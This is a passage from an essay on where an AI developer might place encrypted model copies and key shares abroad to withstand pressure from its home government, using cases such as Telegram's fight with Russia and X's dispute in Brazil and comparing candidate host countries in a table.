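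Telegram's dispute with Russia is probably the best example of a company holding out against the state it came from. Durov left Russia in 2014 after refusing to give the security service data on Ukrainian protesters. In 2017 the service demanded Telegram's encryption keys and he refused again, so in April 2018 Russia tried to block the app. The censor blocked millions of internet addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, which disrupted unrelated shops and banks, but most Russians kept using Telegram. Russia gave up in 2020, but it began restricting calls on the app in 2025 and issued its warrant for Durov in 2026.

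Dubai had welcomed Telegram but didn't have to do much to protect it, because Telegram had already moved its founder, staff and servers out of Russia, so Russia had no one to threaten. The founders of Manus went back to China when Beijing summoned them. An American developer's foreign sites would depend on the United States for chips, whereas neither Telegram nor Manus depended on its home state for them.

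Courts inside the host state can also help. A Brazilian judge freed Dzodan after one night, and the British tribunal ruled against the government over the secrecy of Apple's notice. Both remedies were partial, and the British one took almost two years.

### Choosing countries

A company that still wants to disperse can use these cases to choose where. A good host has courts that will rule against their own government, and it isn't a close ally of the home state. Its government has shown that it will resist foreign pressure even when resisting harms the country, and the company has little there for that government to threaten. The table applies these tests to the example company's four foreign countries, to China, and to Brazil, which could replace Canada.

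| Country | Courts | Relationship with Washington | What it could hold over the company | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Independent | Five Eyes ally with a CLOUD Act agreement | A keyholder, many customers and a key-disclosure law | Narrowed its Apple demand under American pressure |
| Canada | Independent | Five Eyes ally | A keyholder and customers | Arrested Meng at American request |
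| Switzerland | Independent | Neutral, but its banks and exporters need the American market | Little besides the keyholder | Resisted over UBS, then settled |
| Japan | Independent | Military ally | A keyholder and the Tokyo copy | Joined American-backed chip controls |
| Brazil | Independent and forceful | Not a close ally | Little, if the company sells nothing there | Tried a former president despite American tariffs |
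| China | Under Communist Party control | Rival | Everything in the country | High, but it would want the model |

No country does well on every test, because the tests conflict. Countries with independent courts tend to sign legal assistance treaties with one another and honour them. A Swiss court would protect the keyholder from an unlawful demand, but it would also enforce a lawful American request made through such a treaty. China would ignore the request, but nobody in China could stop the government from taking the keyholder's share.

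A government's willingness to resist also depends largely on what it would lose by giving in. Switzerland fought for UBS because the bank's collapse would have hurt the whole country. It has no comparable reason to fight for one smart card in a Zurich safe. The company could give it a reason by building a data centre there, hiring researchers and paying tax, but Switzerland could then threaten much more of the company's business. Even then its support might be limited. When the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods in August 2025, Switzerland negotiated, and by November it had promised large investments in America in return for a lower rate.

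Brazil is a candidate because few governments have shown more clearly that they can withstand American pressure. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly because former president Jair Bolsonaro was on trial for plotting a coup. The United States then imposed sanctions on de Moraes, the judge overseeing the case, but the court still convicted Bolsonaro in September. De Moraes also took Starlink's money to pay X's fines. An AI company that expanded to Brazil for protection from Washington would therefore also be exposed to a judiciary strong enough to overrule it.

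These conflicts are easier to manage if the company puts key shares and running copies in different countries. A key share is safest in a country where the company has no office, customers or data centre, because the government there can press only one person and gain only one share. A running copy can't be hidden and will need defending, so it needs good courts and a government that benefits from the service. The example company has put both a share and a copy in Japan. If it moved the Japanese share to Brazil, the Japanese government would have access to only an encrypted file and no part of the key. Moving the Canadian share to another country outside the Five Eyes would leave the United States and Britain one share short.

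The company would then have people or files in at least six countries, each with its own police, tax office and elections. It would need local lawyers available at night, and a rule that keyholders never travel with their shares of the key. It should also decide in advance what it would give up to leave each country. X found out only after 39 days that it wasn't willing to lose Brazil, which de Moraes had probably guessed.
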